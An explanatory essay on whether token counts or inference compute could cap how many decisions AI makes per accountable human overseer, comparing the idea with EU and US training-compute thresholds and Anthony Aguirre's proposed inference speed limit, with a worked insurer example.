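# Inference compute and token counts as measures of how much AI decides

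## What tokens and inference compute are, and how a cap per overseer would work

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, as opposed to building one. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model takes in and puts out. AI companies count both closely, because compute determines how many chips they need and they charge by the token. A society that wanted to limit how much deciding it hands to AI could use either count as its measure, and cap the tokens or compute allowed for each person who answers for the results.

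A language model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running a huge body of text through the calculation and repeatedly correcting the numbers. Inference is the use of the trained model. The software splits a user's text into tokens, and the model calculates its answer one token at a time. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimate in *Photons = Tokens* that a token is three to four characters of English, or about 0.75 words, so a 300-word letter is about 400 tokens. While working on a problem, many current models also produce reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but often never sees.

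The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means operations per second. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI calculates that if every person on Earth did one operation per second, matching that total would take about 400 million years.

As a rule of thumb, producing a token during inference takes about two FLOP per active parameter. The rule counts only active parameters because many models are mixtures of experts, where the network is split into blocks and only some of the blocks run for any given token. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* applies the rule to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It uses a high guess of 400 billion parameters and assumes a quarter are active, which gives 100 billion active parameters and 200 billion FLOP per token. OpenAI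 doesn't disclose these details, and Epoch's range for the total is 100 to 400 billion parameters. Anyone outside a company who converts its tokens into compute would start with at least that much uncertainty.

The motive for a limit is a worry that people will lose influence over economies and states. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these institutions have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers, who can strike, and governments needed taxpayers as well as soldiers, who can refuse orders. As AI takes over the work and the choices, institutions depend on people less and have less reason to serve their interests. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asked, while competition pushes operators to hand over more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises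 the scenario and notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) accepts the danger and calls for "constitutional constraints on delegation". Kulveit and colleagues discuss restricting AI autonomy in particular domains, but they expect such restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value is lost to a limit, the harder firms will try to get round it.

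A limit on how much AI decides needs a quantity that can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, which is close to the ideal quantity, but nobody has a way to measure it. An AI decision could be defined as an output that settles a matter and takes effect without a person choosing the result. Two honest auditors could still apply that definition to the same bank and get very different counts, depending on whether they counted each loan or each of the small choices that went into it.

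Compute is much easier to count. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), training compute is an appealing measure of AI capability because it can be quantified and detected, people can be excluded from it, and few companies make the chips. Inference runs on much the same chips. Tokens already appear on many business customers' bills, and Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* describes them as a meter running in the background. Existing compute rules, however, developed around training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes, and they typically make no assumptions about inference.

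### From compute to decisions

The link between compute and decisions is a piece of bookkeeping:

decisions = inference compute ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per decision)

By definition, a company's compute divided by its FLOP per token equals its number of tokens, and that number divided by the average tokens per decision equals its number of decisions. The growth rate of decisions is therefore the growth rate of compute minus the growth rates of FLOP per token and tokens per decision. Other things equal, decisions rise when either FLOP per token or tokens per decision falls.

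If a company's compute stays flat for a year while its FLOP per token drops by 30 per cent and its tokens per decision by 20 per cent, it ends up making 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8), or about 1.79, times as many decisions as before. An inspector who watched only compute would see no change. (The subtraction is exact for continuous growth rates, but annual changes this large have to be multiplied.) These percentages are invented. Tokens per decision can also rise, as they do when a company switches to a model that reasons at length before it answers, and decisions then grow more slowly than compute.

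Compute can therefore be used to estimate the number of decisions only when the other two terms are known, or there is good reason to think they stay constant. Tokens per decision can differ greatly between models that do the same job. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes a test of 14 open models by Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher of Munich University of Applied Sciences. Reasoning models used an average of 543.5 tokens per question, while standard models, which answer directly, used 37.7. At those rates, a million tokens could produce about 1,800 answers from reasoning models or about 26,500 from standard ones.

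A company also spends tokens on work that decides nothing, such as drafting emails and summarising meetings. In the identity, those tokens count towards the average number of tokens per decision, so the average can rise because staff have started using AI for their correspondence.

Token counts can also bear no relation to how much AI decides. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that inference compute is an insufficient basis for regulating advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps of a task with little supervision. Part of the argument concerns capability rather than volume, but two of its points apply here. Several organisations can run parts of the same work in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another, so that no single meter shows the total. One agent can also store results for another to use later. An insurer could use a few million tokens one night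 to have a model write a scoring program. The next morning, that program could refuse thousands of claims without using any tokens, because it would run as ordinary software.

### An insurer with twenty claims managers

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 20 claims managers, each of whom is the named person responsible for a share of the claims that the company's AI system pays or refuses. The model has 100 billion active parameters, so processing each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Each claim uses 50,000 tokens, which cover the policy, the claimant's documents, the model's reasoning and the final letter. Each claim therefore takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP.

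Now a regulator caps each manager at 100 million tokens a day, which is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on this model. Each manager can then be responsible for up to 2,000 claims a day, and the company can settle up to 40,000. Running at its cap, the insurer would need almost 700 years to use as much compute as one frontier training run, so a regulator would learn little about a claims department from a count of training compute.

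The insurer can change its system, and then it matters whether the regulator wrote the cap in tokens or in FLOP.

| The insurer's system | Claims per manager per day, cap of 100 million tokens | Claims per manager per day, cap of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Half the active parameters | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Half the tokens per claim | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Half of each | 4,000 | 8,000 |
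| Half the active parameters, twice the tokens per claim | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Switching to a smaller model doubles the allowance under the compute cap but doesn't change it under the token cap. The last row shows a problem with the token cap. A small model that needs long reasoning to match a large one uses up the allowance twice as fast, even though it does the same job with the same amount of computation. However, a regulator can apply a token cap without knowing how many parameters the model has.

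A drawback of both caps is that an insurer can process more claims by using fewer tokens on each. Some of the tokens it could most easily cut are reasoning tokens, so an insurer at its cap would have a reason to let the model do less work on each claim, which is presumably the opposite of what claimants would want. The insurer could also appoint more managers, which is what a regulator would hope for, provided the new managers do the job and aren't managers in name only.

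The cap of 100 million tokens is 625 times what a person could read in eight hours. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would get through 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens, in that time. At that rate, a manager who read everything that passed through the model would finish three claims a day.

The mismatch extends beyond insurers. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the world used roughly 125 tokens per person per day in mid-2024, about a paragraph each. They also calculate that, at 2024 efficiency, the highest projection for AI electricity use in the United States in 2028 would be enough to produce 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. This assumes that all the electricity goes to inference, so actual use could be far lower. If everyone read AI output for eight hours a day, more than a quarter of those 225,000 tokens would go unread.

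### What the cap would protect

Whether 2,000 claims a day is too many depends on what the cap is for.

If a person is meant to review every decision, 2,000 claims a day is far too many for one manager. In an eight-hour day, each claim would get 14.4 seconds, enough to read about 60 words. No sensible reviewer would read all 50,000 tokens, much of which would be policy wording. But even if a 600-word summary were enough, a manager could read only 200 a day, with no time left to think about them. Those 200 claims would use 10 million tokens, a tenth of the cap in the example, so a cap that left room for real review would have to be well below 10 million per manager.

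Even that may be generous, because reviewers tire before they run out of hours. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describe how reviewers come to over-trust automated outputs and, faced with a stream of approval requests, approve by reflex. Their remedy includes planting known errors among the items for approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a similar test for AI developers: the share of deliberately flawed proposals that staff override. A low share would be a sign that staff are approving whatever the AI proposes, so their approval would not guarantee that a human had made the decision. Tests like these show more directly than any token count whether humans are making the decisions, and a regulator could use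 them to set the cap, lowering it until managers catch most of the planted errors.

Perhaps the manager only needs to check a sample. At 15 minutes a claim, a manager can examine 32 claims a day, or 1.6 per cent of the day's 2,000. Suppose the AI system gets one claim in a hundred wrong and the manager always recognises a wrong decision. The chance of finding at least one error in a day's sample is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28 per cent, and over a five-day week it is about 80 per cent. The manager will therefore probably learn within a week or two that the system makes mistakes, but the system will mishandle about 100 claims a week and the manager will see only one or two of them.

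The cap does little to help a manager notice problems, because the odds of noticing one depend almost entirely on how many claims the manager checks, rather than on the total. A manager who checks 32 claims out of 200,000 will spot a one-per-cent error rate about as soon as one who checks 32 out of 2,000. But the cap does limit the damage done in the meantime, which would be a hundred times as great with 200,000 claims.

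The least demanding purpose of a cap is to limit how much any one person answers for, whether or not that person looks at it. A known danger of answering for unseen work is taking the blame when an automated system fails. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* cites researcher Madeleine Elish's term for workers in this position, "moral crumple zone". A manager who answers for 2,000 unseen decisions a day is badly exposed to such blame. A cap reduces that exposure but gives the manager no more control. The manager would also need powers such as those Reid and colleagues list, including the authority to stop an agent and to roll back what it has done.

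Tokens are also a poor unit for responsibility. An insurance claim for a cracked windscreen might take about as many tokens as one for a burnt-down house, so a regulator concerned with the stakes would do better to cap the money or the number of claimants. Insurers already number their claims, so the regulator could also cap claims instead of tokens. Counting tokens makes more sense where the work has no natural unit, as with an agent that negotiates with suppliers and rearranges deliveries. It also makes more sense where the regulator does not want to rely on the company's own figures, because an outside provider of the model keeps its own count of the tokens it bills.

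### Where the idea stands

No law or published proposal appears to cap tokens or inference compute per named overseer. The idea is a design assembled from existing parts.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of AI agents' actions exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them. This is a problem even with one person and one agent, and it becomes acute when one person is responsible for many. Present law mostly responds by requiring that a human be involved. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the Harvard JOLT Digest complains that such laws require an overseer to be present without ensuring that the overseer is able to oversee. The Act also predates the wide use of agents, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

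California's No Robo Bosses Act sets rules by type of decision. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone, and requires a human to "corroborate" the output when they rely on one primarily. The governor has since signed the act (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). Tobey and colleagues mention no limit on how many outputs one person may corroborate in a day.

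The Australian study by Reid and colleagues comes closest to proposing a per-overseer cap. It recommends that organisations define a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer, for each level of risk and each period of time. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The study also recommends tying every agent to a named owner and, separately, limiting the resources that agents consume. Together, these three recommendations would make up most of a per-overseer cap, but Reid and colleagues don't combine them. Their per-person limit is on reviews, while their resource limits apply to a whole platform and are meant to contain agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. The recommendations are also for organisations that deploy agents to adopt themselves, with no outside enforcement.

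Other proposals limit compute itself. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would let a user run only a set amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, before needing new permission. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose giving each large AI company a yearly power allowance for inference, to cut emissions and help smaller firms compete. The compute a company may use is its allowance divided by the power it needs per FLOP, so a company that halves its power per FLOP may run twice as much. This is sensible for limiting emissions but not for limiting how much AI decides, because the cap on compute would loosen as companies became more efficient.

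Their allowances can also be traded. In their model, a company's error falls with the compute x it uses, as 1/xᵏ, where k is a positive constant, and each FLOP costs a. Without a cap, the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. When allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and b equal to a, use falls by about 29 per cent. The company's own allowance isn't in the second formula because it determines only how much the company buys or sells, and only the allowance price reduces its use. A per-overseer cap could not work this way, because an insurer that bought another firm's spare tokens would put more claims under the same twenty managers.

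## Training-compute thresholds in law

Laws in Europe and the United States already place duties on a model's developer when the compute used to train the model exceeds a set amount, called a training-compute threshold. These thresholds do not count inference compute. A per-overseer cap would use the same unit and some of the same measuring methods.

### The thresholds and where they stand

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk, meaning that it could significantly affect the whole EU market through its reach or through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious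 incidents.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may contest the presumption by arguing that a model over the threshold is not among the most advanced, though the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The EU's 2026 revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June, left the threshold unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the revision's changes "more cosmetic than real". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives the figure as 10²⁵ and shows no amendment to Article 51. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover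 or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training. Developers above it had to give the government the results of their safety tests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a second threshold in the order, for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A data centre running at that rate would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

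In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) quote in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, he presented the central question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, still uses 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a revenue test, to determine which firms must meet its transparency requirements, as Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

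None of these thresholds limits how much anyone may use a model. A developer that met its duties could train a model with a hundred times the EU's compute threshold and sell a trillion tokens from it every day. The Commission can restrict access to a model to enforce those duties, regardless of how many tokens the model has produced.

### Why lawmakers counted training compute

Few firms can afford a frontier training run. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at tens of millions of euros and said that "a handful of companies" developed such models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models from fewer than 20 organisations that had passed that threshold by the end of 2024, and no known model had passed 10²⁶. Caputo adds that these firms needed scarce chips and large amounts of energy, which regulators could track.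 The rules could therefore apply to a few rich companies and not to users.

Developers can also estimate training compute before they start. For many language models, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is three times the figure for inference, because each pass forward through the model is followed by a pass backward, which works out how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens of training text.

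The guidelines also allow a developer to estimate compute from hardware records, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. This method would work just as well for chips that do inference. It doesn't require any knowledge of the model, so an inspector could use it even if the company wouldn't disclose the model's parameter count.

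The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in estimates of training compute and wants the figure to two significant digits. A developer should make its estimate before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, so the notification can be due before training finishes.

Training-compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers had found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute and data that go into a model and how well it predicts text. Caputo explains that this measure of performance correlates reasonably well with practical abilities, so a regulator could guess roughly how capable the next model would be from the size of its training run.

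Defenders of training-compute thresholds make modest claims for them. Pistillo and Villalobos describe thresholds as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for closer examination, after which evaluations can show which ones are dangerous. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but says it has found nothing more suitable so far.

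Critics noticed the imprecision early. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that thresholds ignore the many techniques that greatly improve a model's performance without adding to its training FLOP. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter objected instead that a threshold encourages developers to design models that fall just under it but are no less dangerous. Hooker's objection became much harder to dismiss when companies began to sell models that reason at length.

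### How inference weakened the proxy

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It scored higher on a mathematics test when it used more compute on each problem, with no change to its parameters. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) that if extra inference can replace training, a model below a legal threshold can perform like one above it.

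Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure, is given 10,000 times the usual inference (four extra orders of magnitude), the rule gives 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. That is well above both the European and American thresholds, but neither would apply to the model. An operator would need to pay for the extra inference only on the few tasks where high performance mattered.

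In February 2025, Ord wrote that fast growth in this kind of inference would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October, he had softened this to "complicate". In the later report, he argued that thresholds may still be worth keeping, because models with large training runs benefit from extra inference too, and the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. He acknowledged in both versions that performance often stops improving after a certain amount of extra inference, although companies keep finding ways to raise that limit.

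Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising the inference compute for a request by two to three orders of magnitude above a baseline saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which gains usually level off. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue for longer, and raising inference compute by five to six orders of magnitude saves three to four orders of training compute.

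Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the popular example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold, and still matched the performance that OpenAI reported for o1. The comparison shows that a model below the threshold could catch up with a leading one, which is already a problem for the threshold. But it can't show that extra inference was the reason, because o1 also reasons at length.

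*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing many models at different amounts of inference. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The study sorted public test results by each model's training compute and by the tokens it produced during the test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

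Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders. Ord's rule of thumb would predict 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7), so extra inference looks slightly more effective in the data than under the rule. The table puts the estimates on a common scale.

| Estimate | Extra inference needed to offset a tenfold cut in training compute |
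|---|---|
| Ord, rule of thumb | about 27 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | about 10 to 32 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | about 18 to 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA-diamond | about 14 times, in tokens |

The last row is in tokens, and the difference in compute is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs fewer FLOP per token. Under the standard recipe for getting the most out of a given amount of training compute, the number of parameters grows with the square root of that compute, so a tenfold reduction in training compute cuts the FLOP per token by a factor of about 3.2. On that assumption, 14.4 times the tokens would take about 4.6 times the compute. This correction is rough because many developers depart from the recipe.

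The same data also limit the criticism. In Ruiloba Portilla's results, gains from extra tokens levelled off for models from every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so an operator with a small model can't match the best models just by using more tokens. Newer models seem able to use more tokens before they stop improving, though the gain from each extra token shows no consistent trend.

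How much the extra tokens help also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller from the same increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

These findings come from a small number of public results, mostly in science and mathematics. Many of the figures are estimates because developers don't disclose the training compute of most closed models. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the operator keeps the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a coding test on which a thousandfold increase in inference compute through repeated sampling was equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase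 in training compute. The plateau may therefore be higher than in Ruiloba Portilla's curves, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### Proposals to count inference

An obvious fix is to count inference towards the threshold, and the EU already does this in one situation. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data for a new model, the Commission's guidelines require it to count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discards. But only compute used "prior to deployment" counts, which excludes inference for customers.

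Pistillo and Villalobos would extend the count to inference for customers. They propose converting any unusually high inference compute per request into the training compute it replaces, and adding that to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP per request and actually uses 10¹⁵. They treat the excess as worth two orders of training compute, which lifts the model to 10²⁶ FLOP and over the EU's line. (They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, but 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ is four.)

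The baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 50 billion parameters uses that much to generate one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use 1,000 times the baseline, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would catch almost every use of the model, including routine ones.

Caputo's broader suggestion is to count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would watch for inference that exceeded the model's training compute by some margin and report it, unless the customer was authorised or trusted. Caputo concedes that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for. It might also fail if dangerous uses do not need unusual amounts of compute.

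The result would depend heavily on whose inference the cloud company added together. A token takes three times as much compute in training as in inference, so a model's inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that is about 50 trillion tokens. The whole world would have used that many in about 50 days at the rate Litowitz and colleagues estimate for mid-2024, so a company that counted all users together would flag any popular model. The insurer with twenty claims managers, running at its cap every day, would need 68 years to process as many.

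Caparelli Piochi's poster proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a model can do in a single call, rather than adding inference to the FLOP count. Developers would also test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The EU has moved some way in this direction, as Ord notes, because the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. But a declared maximum per call is of little use for measuring volume. Caparelli Piochi observes that one task for an AI agent can involve hundreds of calls, and an operator could stay within the maximum on every one.

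Ord had already explained in February 2025 why a threshold that included inference would be awkward. The existing thresholds are meant to separate systems that could be dangerous from those that can't be, so that regulators can ignore the second group. If inference counted, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The law would then regulate, in Ord's words, "dangerous uses of objects" rather than dangerous objects, which is harder. Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from extra inference, but thinks it would make the rules more complex and less clear. The October report raises the option of testing capabilities directly, which the EU's law permits and SB 53, as enacted, does not.

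This is a strong objection to a law about dangerous models, but a per-overseer cap is meant to regulate uses. It should cover an insurer that uses a harmless model to refuse 2,000 claims a day, even if another customer uses the same model to write birthday cards.

### What carries over to a cap per overseer

Developers plan training runs and reserve chips months ahead, so they can tell the regulator what they are going to do. An insurer can't plan its inference use this way because claims depend on events such as hailstorms. It would also have to produce a new figure for every manager every day, which for twenty managers and 250 working days is 5,000 figures a year, while a developer keeps one running total for each model. Daily inference figures do have an advantage for inspectors. If they miss a training run, the model exists and may already be on sale, but if they miss a bad week in a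 claims department, they can look at the next one. A sudden fall in a manager's token count would also be worth asking about.

The number of people to supervise changes even more. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. That may be enough to supervise a few dozen developers. The hypothetical insurer alone has about as many claims managers as there were organisations in the world with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. A regulator could reduce the number of reporting firms by collecting token counts from the companies that sell access to models, but those companies would still have to know which manager each token belonged to, and the existing thresholds don't require anyone to trace compute to a person.

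Training compute became a proxy for capability because researchers had measured the relationship across many models and found it fairly regular. No comparable body of evidence connects tokens with decisions. If the insurer switched to a model with a tenth of the training compute, and its tokens per claim rose by the GPQA-diamond factor of 14.4, a token cap would cut each manager's allowance from 2,000 claims a day to about 139. A FLOP cap would cut it to about 440, with a rough correction for the smaller model using less compute per token. Either cap would cut the allowance even though the managers' ability to oversee the claims had not changed.

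This would give the insurer a reason to prefer models with more training compute, because those models could settle more claims within the same token allowance. A cap meant to restrain the use of AI might therefore push companies towards the most capable systems, which face extra scrutiny under training-compute thresholds.

Existing laws use their numbers as triggers for extra duties, so errors matter less than they would with a ceiling. If the EU's threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has some extra work but can contest the presumption and keep selling the model. A ceiling set too low stops the insurer from paying claims. With the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows, a reported 100 million tokens could mean anything from 70 to 130 million, or between 1,400 and 2,600 claims, and a company working at its limit would have a strong incentive to choose a low estimate. Wachter's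 concern about developers who aim just below the threshold applies even more to a ceiling, because insurers would reach it every busy day.

Some proposals would use compute thresholds as ceilings. An international agreement proposed by MIRI's technical governance team would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would limit the size of a single training run, but a company could still use a permitted model it had trained as much as it liked. Limits on the rate of inference, such as the one Aguirre proposes, are closer to a per-overseer cap.

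A regulator could also keep a threshold but base it on how many tokens each person oversees. If one manager oversaw more than 100 million tokens a day, for instance, the insurer might have to run the planted-error tests that Reid and colleagues recommend and report how many errors the manager caught. The token count could then be as rough as the EU's estimates of training compute, because it would be used only to determine which managers had to be tested.

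## Aguirre's proposed speed limit on AI inference

Most compute rules apply to training, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre would also limit how fast AI systems run. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), proposes two hard caps. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any model output, and no system could produce outputs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would also report the compute they use to train and run any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At first they would file good-faith estimates each quarter, but eventually every output would carry a cryptographically attested count.

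Aguirre proposes the caps to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control. He doesn't intend them to limit how much people delegate to AI.

The speed limit was originally much lower and had more to do with human oversight. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an earlier version of the essay, Aguirre (2024) argued that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs much faster than they do. That version required closer verification of any cluster of chips capable of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a footnote treated the same figure as the limit. Aguirre had estimated that an AI needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text at human speed.

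The estimate probably makes AI look much slower than it is. It uses a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4 and assumes that seven tokens a second would keep up with human thought. At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, GPT-4 would need 280 trillion active parameters to use that much compute, so the leaked figure is probably about a thousand times too high. The hypothetical insurer's model, at 200 billion FLOP per token, would need only 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to produce seven tokens a second. The 2024 limit would have let it run about 7,000 times faster, and the 2025 cap is 10,000 times higher than the 2024 limit.

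Aguirre still worries about delegation in the 2025 essay, arguing that chief executives and military commanders will hand over more and more decisions because their rivals do, until they only click to approve what the AI suggests. As a remedy, Aguirre proposes strict liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A company could avoid the strict liability by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. The insurer would probably qualify for this exemption, no matter how many claims its managers let the model decide.

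### How Aguirre counts computation

The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define the count by working backwards from a single output, such as a letter refusing a claim. A computation belongs to the letter's "compute causal graph" if changing its result could have changed the letter. Leaving a computation out requires a clear reason to believe it made no difference. The graph includes the computation used to train the model and process the claim. If another AI wrote any of the input, its computation counts too, and the tracing continues back until "a human has provided a significant change to the input".

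The 10²⁷ cap limits the Output Compute, which is the total for the whole graph. The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between that output and the previous one. For one model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

Together, the caps limit how long a system can work at full speed without human input. If an agent's outputs keep feeding into its next steps, its Output Compute keeps growing. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would add 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would start halfway to the cap and reach it after about 58 days. However, the table of risk tiers in the appendixes applies the 10²⁷ figure to training compute alone, and on that reading the agent could run indefinitely.

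Under Aguirre's proposal, a distilled model's training compute includes that of the stronger model whose outputs it learned from. If a company used a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to teach a small one, and training the small one took 10²³ FLOP, the small model would count as slightly over 10²⁶. This would stop developers from getting under a training threshold by distilling a model that is over it. Ord warns that companies may use inference during training, in repeated rounds of distillation, and leave policymakers with less insight into what the latest models can do. Aguirre's count would help with this because it would add the compute from each round to the next. The rule does not change the speed limit, though, and a small model can produce more tokens than a large one at the same FLOP/s.

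A model might write a scoring program overnight that then refuses claims as ordinary software. A token meter misses this, but the causal graph also accounts for it. The program's code affects every refusal, so the compute used to write it is part of each refusal's Output Compute.

Output Compute doesn't work for a daily total, however, because it would count shared computation again for each decision. If the model used 5 million tokens to write the program, adding up 2,000 refusals would attribute 10 billion tokens to the manager. Training compute makes the problem worse. If the insurer's model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the 10¹⁶ FLOP it uses on a claim adds only a billionth to the claim's Output Compute. A regulator who wanted a total for each manager would have to leave out training and count shared computation only once.

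### Where the count restarts

The human cut-off brings Aguirre's accounting close to a per-overseer measure. Apart from training, it counts only the AI computation done since a person last made a significant change. If an agent had negotiated with suppliers by itself for a month, its latest email would have a month of computation behind it. If its manager had rewritten its instructions that morning, the email might have only a few hours' worth.

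The cut-off works less well for insurance claims, because any human can restart the count. The claimant usually writes the description that begins a claim, so the count would restart with each of these claims even if no manager looked at them. If the claimant had a chatbot write the description, the chatbot's computation would be included in the count for the insurer's letter. A rule about accountable overseers would have to let only the responsible manager restart the count.

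The rule would also have to define a significant change, which Aguirre does not do. Asking whether a change could have altered the decision, as the causal graph does for computations, would be a better test than counting the words changed. If the test were the number of words, polishing a whole letter without changing the decision would restart the count, but changing "refuse" to "pay" might not. Even under the better test, a manager who read the file carefully and agreed with the model would get no credit, having changed nothing. Counting approval as a contribution would fix this, but it would also give credit to a manager who approved everything by reflex.

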